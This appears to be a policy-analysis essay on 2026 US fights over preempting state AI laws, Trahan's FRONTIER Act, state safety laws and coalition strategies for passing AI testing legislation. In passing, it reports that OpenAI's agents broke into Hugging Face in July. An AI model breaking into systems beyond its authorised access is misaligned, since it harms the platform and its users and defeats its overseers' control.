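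State officials also had a reason to oppose the ban that was unrelated to AI, since it would have taken away their power to make laws. The Republican governors wrote that they supported "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance". Many of them would not lobby for a federal testing law, which would give power to Washington. Senate procedure also helped the ban's opponents, because senators could remove the ban without voting against the rest of the bill. Republican leaders wanted to pass the whole bill by July 4 and lost little by dropping one clause.

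Bannon's calls suggest another explanation, that national right-wing media mattered more than anyone in Tennessee. He and the local groups were pressing Blackburn in the same direction, so nobody can say which of them changed her mind. But she had already objected in May, weeks before the deal with Cruz, so Bannon was probably not the main reason she opposed the ban. His calls may be why she abandoned the compromise so quickly.

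### Preemption returns

The 99 senators' vote did not settle the question of preemption, because not all of them opposed preemption itself. House leaders tried to attach it to the annual defense bill in fall 2025 and gave up in early December. Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

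Blackburn wrote her own preemption bill in early 2026, but lawyers disagree about how much state law it would override. National Law Review describes it as overriding state laws on how AI developers manage catastrophic risk, and most state laws on digital replicas, such as AI copies of a singer's voice. The law firm Reed Smith reads it as a federal floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed. If National Law Review is right, Blackburn was willing to override the state laws AI safety groups care about most, along with many laws like Tennessee's.

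Opponents of preemption also introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, which would cancel Trump's order (Don Beyer's office, *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*). Its five sponsors were all Democrats, three from California and one each from Virginia and Maryland. AI safety work clusters in or near six states, including these three. The sponsors were a much less varied group than the coalition that defeated the ban in 2025, and the bill has not become law.

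The technology industry's best-known estimate in favor of preemption comes from the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. He estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from companies adopting AI faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if a national standard saved far less, it would still spare companies some duplicated paperwork.

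AI safety advocates could also accept preemption in exchange for testing or audits. Companies and many Republicans want preemption and might agree to those terms. The Senate draft of September 2026 contained roughly that bargain. By defending state laws, the coalition protects existing AI safety laws but makes that bargain harder to reach.

### Three versions of Lori Trahan's bill

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, changed her position on preemption twice in 2026 while constituents were campaigning against it. Her bill had three versions.

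| Date in 2026 | Text | Effect on state laws | Lead sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Three-year freeze on state rules for developing AI | Jay Obernolte (R-California), Trahan |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | No new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Obernolte, Trahan |
| November 19 | Revised FRONTIER Act, summary only | Stronger state laws stay in force | Trahan |

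The July bill updates the June draft's sections on the Commerce Department, and the November text revises the July bill. Trahan had not published the full revised text by November 29.

The campaign against Trahan apparently began before the June draft came out. MacKenzie's *Voters Warn Trahan* describes a petition, signed by more than 3,800 Massachusetts voters, asking her not to cosponsor a ban on state AI laws. Its backers included ARI, Encode, the consumer group Public Citizen and an Indivisible chapter in the Acton area, whose spokesperson called Trahan "our Congresswoman". If the signers were spread evenly over the state's nine House districts, about 420 lived in hers. That is more than double the 190 or so contacts that the Michigan phone experiment implies for a congressional district, though signing a petition takes less effort than calling.

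The petition didn't work at first, and Trahan released the draft with Obernolte. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts that same week opposing preemption, which Carson called a "generational mistake" (Roll Call, 2026). On June 16, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states asked Congress to remove the freeze. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The next day, Massachusetts organizations including several Indivisible chapters and the state branch of Common Cause wrote to Trahan asking her to reconsider.

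Lori Trahan answered that the draft reshaped state power without removing it. The federal government would regulate how companies develop AI models, while states would still regulate how people use them. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds that the draft would turn the leading state laws on transparency and audits into national standards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal proposal so far on advanced AI, but he also thought its preemption was so sweeping that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

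### What changed in July

The July bill preempted much less state law than the June draft. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, it left states free to protect minors, regulate how people and businesses use AI, and apply their general laws to AI companies. Public Knowledge, a consumer group in Washington that had opposed the June draft, supported the July bill. In its *ICYMI*, Trahan's office credits seven weeks of feedback from such groups for the narrower preemption.

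But according to the same summary, the remaining clause was aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These are the main state laws on catastrophic AI risk. The June freeze would have ended after three years, while the July preemption had no end date. So the first round of changes protected the subjects that most of the coalition cared about, such as children and privacy, but not the AI safety laws.

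AI safety groups had mixed feelings about the trade, because the July bill was stronger in other ways. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violations. The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed evaluator. In *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, calls the bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft but says some important issues remain. Another group wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

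### Why did Trahan accept stronger state laws in November?

The election is the most likely reason for the timing. While Democrats were in the minority, Trahan needed a Republican partner to get a hearing for her bill, and Obernolte wanted a national standard. Democrats won the House on November 3, and she published the new version 16 days later. Axios's reporting supports this explanation because it predicted in June, five months before the election, that if Democrats won, they would probably use their own framework, with fewer concessions on preemption.

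Trahan's party had also opposed the draft from the start. On June 4, the House Democrats' commission on AI rejected it because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, *STATEMENT*, 2026). Trahan needed those colleagues' votes whatever her constituents thought.

Public alarm explains less, though it probably made Trahan more eager to pass something. The July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came up when the sponsors introduced the bill. But alarm doesn't obviously favor state laws. When it peaked in September, senators were negotiating a bill that would have overridden those laws.

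Constituents may have had some influence too. They warned Trahan in the petition and letters that she would lose support at home over preemption, which gave her a reason to drop it once she no longer needed Obernolte. But Democrats who faced no similar campaign have also proposed leaving stronger state laws in force. Adam Schiff of California did so in an AI bill he introduced in December, and Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California did so in a draft. This suggests that most of the change was party-wide, and that Trahan would probably have moved without the campaign in her district, though perhaps later or less far.

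The campaign also took place in a sympathetic state. Massachusetts has many AI researchers and an active progressive movement, so groups there could quickly find people who lived in Trahan's district. Her case is weak evidence of what the same groups could do in a district in Kansas.

### Do members follow their party or their state?

In June 2026, NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, published a database of what members of Congress thought about AI. Anusha Mathur, its author, read public statements and bills and classified 256 members as generally positive, generally critical or mixed. (Her party totals of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents add up to 255.) She then emailed every member to check, conducted ten interviews and received 38 written statements.

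Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive about AI, and fewer than 15 percent, or at most 17 members across both chambers, were critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60 percent were critical and fewer than 15 percent were positive.

The comments from two California Republicans fit the idea that party matters more than place. Tom McClintock told Mathur that "the less government is involved in this, the better." Vince Fong said more regulation would stifle innovation, much as Troy Downing of Montana did. Both Californians sided with their party despite living in the state with the most AI safety supporters. But they represent inland districts far from Berkeley, and a few quotations cannot show how a whole delegation thinks.

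Mathur acknowledges that the sorting was subjective. She initially put about a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but moved them after their offices protested that the label was too simple. The database also leaves out more than half of Congress. Members who have said nothing about AI may be less partisan on the subject, and a campaign would most want to reach them.

A senator can also be positive about AI without opposing safety tests. Mathur could count a senator as positive for wanting faster data center permits, though that senator might still vote for audits. She found no Republican who opposed all regulation. The database also doesn't test whether organized constituents could change a member's mind, because few Republicans had heard from any. It records the parties' positions before the September warnings and the November election.

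### State laws on advanced AI

California and New York, where many people in the field live, have both passed AI safety laws. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take safety precautions, undergo audits and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it focused more on models' size and cost than on how risky their uses were. AI companies and several of California's members of Congress had opposed it.

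Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who wrote SB 1047, introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, the next year. The AI company Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but it does not require audits. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

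Wiener kept working on AI legislation after his first bill failed, and he is a good example of what concentrated supporters can do when they and their organizations are close to a legislator. But the bill's failure also shows the limits of such support in a state where the AI companies are concentrated too.

Illinois complicates the comparison because it is outside the six states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that Illinois lawmakers passed their own bill on advanced AI models shortly before Trahan's June draft. All three states have Democratic governors and legislatures, so party control fits the pattern slightly better than the location of AI researchers does.

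### What Republican-led states passed

Republican-led states have passed many AI laws too. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), a paper from the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, uses a Vanderbilt University database to count state AI bills in 2025. By August, 219 of 1,065 bills had become law, 136 of them in states that Trump had won. Texas, Georgia, North Dakota, Montana and Utah were among the leaders.

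The 31 states Trump won enacted 136 of 448 AI bills, or 30 percent, while the other states enacted 83 of 617, or 13 percent. Both groups averaged about 4.4 new laws per state.

These totals are a poor measure of AI safety legislation, because most of the laws are minor or apply to a single sector. Some only create a task force or provide money. Winters and Weiland also cite a stricter count of bills that apply to private companies in general. Of those 56 bills, only six had passed by July 2025.

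Texas, a large Republican state, enacted HB 149, which bans AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. It also bars government agencies from using AI to give people social scores. The state attorney general can seek fines of up to $200,000 for some violations. The law doesn't require companies to test their most advanced models for catastrophic risks.

In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who had worked at Google, introduced an AI safety bill, HB 286. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it without dissent. On February 12, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically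 opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state senate.

Utah Republicans were evidently open to a law much like California's, at least until their party's president objected. In June, Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican state senator in a primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote. Opposing the White House on AI did not end his career, though the result doesn't show that voters chose him because of the AI bill. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes similar pressure on Republicans in Florida. A member of Congress from Utah would face the same pressure while working more closely with the president than state legislators do.

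### Federal bills in December 2026

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 was the only AI law in a selective tracker that the law firm Steptoe (2026) updated in August. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them. The House passed it 409 to 2, and First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it. A broad coalition can therefore pass an AI law, but this one had identifiable victims, the White House's help and few opponents willing to vote no. A law requiring AI companies to test their models would have none of those advantages.

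*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills on advanced AI that were attracting the most attention by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer (D-Virginia), Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies |
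| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D-California) | Licensed independent organizations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (D-Massachusetts) | Licensed independent organizations |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would require models to meet federal safety standards and make developers liable for some harm their models cause to others. It would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, so the government could stop AI systems from doing AI research without people. But most of the Act's requirements would take effect only after 18 months. The MONITOR Act would require a company to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards.

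Four of the five sponsors of the new FRONTIER Act come from the six states where AI safety work clusters. The fifth, Maloy, is the only Republican. The July version had three sponsors from each party, according to a release from Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Two of those Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, came from outside the six states. Obernolte is still talking with Trahan but has not formally joined the new version. Changing the preemption clause pleased its critics but may have driven away the bill's earlier Republican sponsors.

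Older bills have sponsors from more places. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill has sponsors from Missouri and Connecticut, and Moran and Lieu's "kill switch" bill has sponsors from Texas and California. These bills will all expire when this Congress ends on January 3, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The new Democratic majorities make it much easier to block preemption than to pass any of these bills. Republicans will no longer be able to put a ban on state laws into a reconciliation bill, and 41 of the 56 Democratic senators could stop an ordinary preemption bill with a filibuster. But Trump's order against state AI laws will stay in force, because Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to cancel it over his veto.

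President Trump's position on testing is less fixed than his statements suggest. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect codify the administration's current approach to model releases. Trump might find it easier to sign a bill that resembles what his officials already do.

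An AI safety bill will still need votes from at least four Republican senators for cloture. Hawley is a plausible first vote because he already sponsors a testing bill. Cruz and John Thune of South Dakota took part in the September talks, but the bill they were negotiating would have overridden state laws. To win the remaining Republican votes, the coalition may therefore have to accept some of the preemption it has been blocking since 2025.

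## How could AI safety gain supporters in more places, and at what cost?

AI safety groups could bargain harder over preemption if Republican senators heard from more supporters in their own states. The groups could start local coalitions, ally with churches, unions and other federations that already have members across the country, or join residents fighting data centers. The entries in this table are rough judgments.

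| Route | Reach | Speed | Main cost | Control of the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New local groups | One city at a time | A first meeting within months, a national network in years | Volunteers' time | High |
| Existing federations | Millions of members, in most districts | Signatures within months, local action uncertain | Support for partners' own priorities | Shared |
| Data center opponents | Hundreds of groups in nearly every state | Already active | Ties to unrelated demands, and perhaps to one party | Low |

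### A new group in Pittsburgh

Max Blair, an oboist in the Pittsburgh Symphony, founded the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition in February 2026. In an April commentary for PublicSource, a local news site, he described it as a nonpartisan group that wants federal legislation and an international treaty on the most advanced AI systems.

Blair says the work takes him two to six hours a week. He recruits organizations, lists them on a simple website and asks congressional offices for meetings. The League of Women Voters of Greater Pittsburgh and the local musicians' union joined early, but then recruiting slowed. He had expected to need at least 15 member organizations before an office would take him seriously, but an aide to one of the area's House members met with him when he had far fewer.

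The aide was worried about AI and had been urging the member to take the risk more seriously. The member kept replying that he needed to see that his constituents considered it a top priority. This account is secondhand, and the member may have been using his constituents as a polite excuse. But the person who reported it had no obvious reason to invent it, and accounts of an office citing a lack of constituent pressure as the obstacle are rare.

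After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Blair sent the office news coverage and analysis. That led to a longer meeting with the aide who handles AI, who has welcomed his updates since. Blair acknowledges that the coalition is only one case and has not yet produced a law or even a public statement. Organizing is also easier in Pittsburgh than in most cities, because Carnegie Mellon University has made it a center of AI research. An organizer in Wichita would have fewer people to start with.

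Blair asked the member to work toward a treaty and to introduce a nonbinding resolution in favor of one. A House member can do little about a treaty, because treaties need the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. The resolution could end in a symbolic vote, as the nuclear freeze did. A request to cosponsor a testing bill would be easier for the office to act on, and the coalition could more easily check whether the member had done it.

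Blair thinks someone who avoided his mistakes could get a first meeting in about a month. Groups like his in the districts of 60 undecided members would take 120 to 360 volunteer hours a week, which is only about the work of three to nine full-time employees. Finding 60 people who will keep going when recruiting slows is harder, especially since grassroots groups in the field have had little money to hire organizers.

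### Churches, unions and parents' groups

Existing federations could reach far more people. In January 2026, about 90 religious, labor, conservative and progressive leaders met in New Orleans without knowing who else was coming. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization, invited them and deliberately left out the AI industry. They agreed on 33 principles, each approved by at least 94 percent of those present.

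The institute published the result in March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). More than 900 people and 313 organizations have since signed it. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the first supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the parents' group Parents RISE! and Progressive Democrats of America. Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader endorsed it.

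The American Federation of Teachers alone reports 1.875 million members (*AFT Demands Financial Regulators Investigate AI Bubble Risks to Workers’ Retirement Security*, 2026), an average of about 4,300 per House district, though the union is much stronger in some states than in others. If one member in 23 called about a testing bill, an average district would reach the roughly 190 contacts that the Michigan phone experiment implies. No AI safety group could recruit that many people by 2027.

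But a union president can sign a declaration without consulting any local chapters, whereas the old federations took their priorities from chapter delegates. It is hard to find evidence that the declaration has led any signatory's local members to press Congress for safety tests. Better signs of local support would be a resolution at a state convention, a union scorecard that rates legislators on a vote about testing, or a local president asking members to call about a bill. In Pittsburgh, the League chapter and the musicians' local joined the coalition themselves, which probably means more to the local representative than a national signature.

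Some of the declaration's best-known signatories also speak for fewer people than they seem to. The Future of Life Institute at first listed the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, as a signatory, but according to a correction in Nguyen's article, the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The Tech Institute's statement supports only "the spirit" of the principles and adds eight demands, including stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection. Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals endorsed the declaration as an individual, which does not commit the association's churches.

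Those churches may be the most valuable potential allies, because they have members in Republican states and can reach the primary voters whom Republican senators fear. Unions could do less in those states. The separate Pro-Human AI Coalition, which Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute helped found, includes more than 50 organizations from four continents. Many of them do research, policy work or philanthropy, so they can supply expertise but few voters in states like Kansas.

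The institute has also tried to reach the public directly. Hardin describes an advertising campaign of up to $8 million (up to $1.6 million per state on average) in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all outside the six states where AI safety work clusters. The 2009 climate campaign spent far more on advertisements and still lacked local people whom senators knew, so the institute's campaign will matter more if it persuades viewers to join a group.

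The movement held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15 to press Congress to act faster, with Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders on the program (Javaid, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*). Senate Republicans still did not discuss AI in depth at their policy lunch that day. Famous allies can attract reporters, but a senator from Idaho has more reason to raise the subject with colleagues after hearing from Idaho pastors and teachers.

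### Opponents of data centers

By one count, more than 800 local groups in 49 states were already fighting data center projects in 2026, after the number of groups more than doubled in the first three months of the year. PauseAI US, by comparison, was active in 20 cities.

These groups also cross party lines. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, backed restrictions on very large data centers in ten cities and villages in November. All ten passed, some with more than 70 percent of the vote (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). In Howell Township, Michigan, an organizer told a local newspaper that his side included young goths and grandmothers with walkers. Understanding AI reports that more than a hundred people spoke against the project there at a planning meeting that lasted past 2 a.m. The developer later withdrew it.

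The ballot measures covered less of the country than the groups do. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Mansoor (2026) reports in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* that most of the places that passed restrictions were in Ohio and Illinois, and that the new Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas have promised to pause construction. For the first time since 1996, Democrats won control of the Georgia commission that regulates electricity prices.

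*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win several important races. Ruddock is more careful, pointing out that a single issue rarely decides a statewide election and that voters were also angry about grocery prices, corruption and immigration enforcement. The ballot measures are better evidence of what people think about data centers, because they dealt only with that issue.

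### Would a data center campaign produce a safety law?

Opposition to data centers might not help pass AI safety legislation, because legislators can meet most of the opponents' demands without regulating AI models or requiring companies to test them. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity costs, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). In Howell, almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. James Talarico, the new Democratic senator from Texas, has called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which may cost Texas about $3.3 billion.

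Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York have tried to join the two causes. In March they introduced a bill to ban data center construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The ban would temporarily give local opponents what they want, and it would give AI companies a reason to accept safety rules so that they could build again. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, said the proposal responded to a real concern. But one experienced forecaster gave it a "less than zero" chance of passing in the Republican Congress, and even in the new Congress it would face a filibuster and Trump's veto.

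Local opponents of data centers could also help by slowing the industry down. Companies canceled more than 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, according to the news site Heatmap. But companies can build elsewhere. A developer who gave up on Matthews, North Carolina, proposed a similar project about a hundred miles away, and OpenAI is building a large data center in the United Arab Emirates. Residents who have kept a project out of their town may also see no reason to stay active.

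Data centers use little water compared with farms and factories, as Understanding AI explains, yet water is the most common complaint about them. Some AI safety advocates know this. If they repeat the complaint to please their allies, they are being dishonest and risk their reputation for accuracy, which is much of what they can offer a congressional aide. They could talk about electricity instead, since data centers use a great deal of it and sometimes raise other customers' bills.

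### Diluted aims and party labels

Alliances with federations can change what people mean by "AI safety". The declaration's signers say chatbots should be tested before release, as drugs are, but the harms they want tested for include suicidal thoughts and worsening mental illness. Other principles cover the loss of human control, for example by calling for off-switches and a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe. But an organization can sign on to all 33 principles and work on only the two or three that matter to its members.

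On September 8, 2026, the American Federation of Teachers announced a safety and privacy standard for schools (*AFT, UFT and Microsoft Announce ‘National AI Safety & Privacy Standard’*, 2026). A week later, its president, Randi Weingarten, asked regulators to investigate what a collapse in AI investment would do to members' retirement savings. On September 20, the union urged officials to treat safety as seriously as innovation (*AI safety must be the priority*, 2026). These are reasonable priorities for teachers, but a representative could satisfy the union on student privacy and still vote against a testing bill.

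Some dilution is worth accepting, because committees pay more attention to bills with many kinds of supporters. The coalition that defeated the ten-year ban on state AI laws largely avoided dilution, since its members only had to oppose one clause. Groups that want to pass a law, however, have to agree on what it should require. They would probably do best to ask each ally to support one named bill and leave everything else out of the agreement.

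Becoming identified with one party could do AI safety more damage. *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (Canary Media, 2026) reports that Democrats who campaigned on reining in data centers swept races for Congress and governor. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) describes a letter threatening "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who would not commit to safety regulation. Such a threat may work in a Democratic primary, but a Republican senator who hears about AI safety mainly from progressive groups has a reason to treat it as the other party's cause, as Republicans came to treat climate policy after 2008.

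Some people in AI safety are also uncomfortable with the left as an ally. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears human extinction from AI, attended a joint protest in Britain and complained of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech" mood. The labor journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk alienates some people on the labor left, who think companies exaggerate what AI can do. The declaration's organizers got people from both sides to agree on principles, but getting them to work together on a bill for a year will be harder.

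### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics, including potential allies of AI safety campaigns, have argued for years that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If that were true, a civil rights group or union would have good reason to stay away from these campaigns.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. They randomly assigned participants to read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of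 causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

People who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They showed no consistent drop in concern about immediate harms. The only worrying sign was in the second study, where they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. In every group in the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

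The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly finds that, in public debate, attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. But participants in the experiments read five headlines, which is very different from following a campaign for months. The experiments also don't show whether warnings of catastrophe change what institutions fund and regulate, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Even if voters can worry about several things at once, a committee chair with time for one AI markup must choose between bills.

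An AI safety group that joins a campaign on electricity prices has the opposite worry, that people will stop paying attention to catastrophic risks. But it also needs people to act, and warnings about extinction seem to do little to motivate them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and cannot easily imagine themselves facing extinction. Several of them work for organizations that design campaigns, so they have an interest in showing that messaging matters.

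A British trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026 supports the same conclusion. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. American voters may differ, but the gap is large. A local organizer could reasonably open a meeting with job losses or chatbots, provided the meeting still ends with a request for a testing law.

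### The charge that outsiders run red-state campaigns

Opponents have already attacked AI safety groups for working in places where they have few members. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) examined the work of Encode and the Secure AI Project in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Both groups hired lobbyists in each state shortly before Republican legislators introduced bills requiring AI companies to publish safety plans. In Nebraska, they used the same law firm and spent nearly $50,000 between January and mid-March.

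Encode also gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, in January 2026, days before he introduced his AI safety bill. Encode paid for a poll in Utah and used the results in mass texts urging voters to contact their legislators. The two groups run Tennesseans for AI Safety from Washington and San Francisco. The Examiner ties Encode's funding to Pierre Omidyar, a billionaire who supports liberal causes. It also reports that the Secure AI Project doesn't disclose its donors and that its leader used to work for Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy.

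Encode's co-executive director, Adam Billen, replied that the group is nonpartisan and works with officials of both parties at every level of government. A spokesman for the Secure AI Project said it supports legislators in both parties and that the public in every state where it works strongly favors guardrails. He thought this was probably one reason so many elected officials approached the project about legislation.

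The timing does not show that the groups created these legislators' interest in AI. Lobbyists usually look for lawmakers who already agree with them, and Fiefia's background in technology could explain his interest. His primary win came two months after the article appeared. The industry's super PACs also spend outside money in many states. But the groups' reply relies on polls, which measure support rather than membership. Their reply would be stronger if Tennesseans for AI Safety had local officers, dues-paying members in Knoxville and Memphis, and a published budget.

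### Where to start when time is short

Building that kind of membership takes time. MADD needed about five years to reach 300 chapters, although the nuclear freeze and Indivisible spread faster.

A federation that began in 2027 and grew as quickly as MADD would have 300 chapters in 2032, which may be too late given how quickly AI is advancing. In the first eight months after Blair founded his coalition, it built a relationship with one congressional office. Over the same period, Anthropic announced a model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public, and the Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings followed.

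The lack of time is the best argument for starting with pivotal members. By extrapolation from the Michigan experiment, a campaign would need about 83,000 callers to cover every House district but only 8,600 to cover ten states the size of Utah. Texas alone would take nearly as many as those ten states, because it has about nine times Utah's population. A group with money for ten organizers could send them to states whose Republican senators have no firm position on testing, and leave Massachusetts and California to the people already there.

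Existing organizations would be most useful in those states. An organizer who arrives in February cannot recruit a thousand people by summer, but could ask a church network, a League of Women Voters chapter and a data center group to bring members to a meeting about one bill. Legislators would then hear the request from local people, which is also the best protection against accusations that outsiders control the campaign.

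The main risk of a campaign that covers only ten states is choosing the wrong senators. The fourth Republican vote for a strict testing bill may come from a different state than the fourth vote for a bill that includes preemption, and an incident could change several members' minds in a week. The campaign would then have nobody to call on in the states it left out. Advocates can reduce this risk by keeping at least one trained volunteer in each of those states that has a Republican senator, which would take a few hours a week if Blair's experience is typical.
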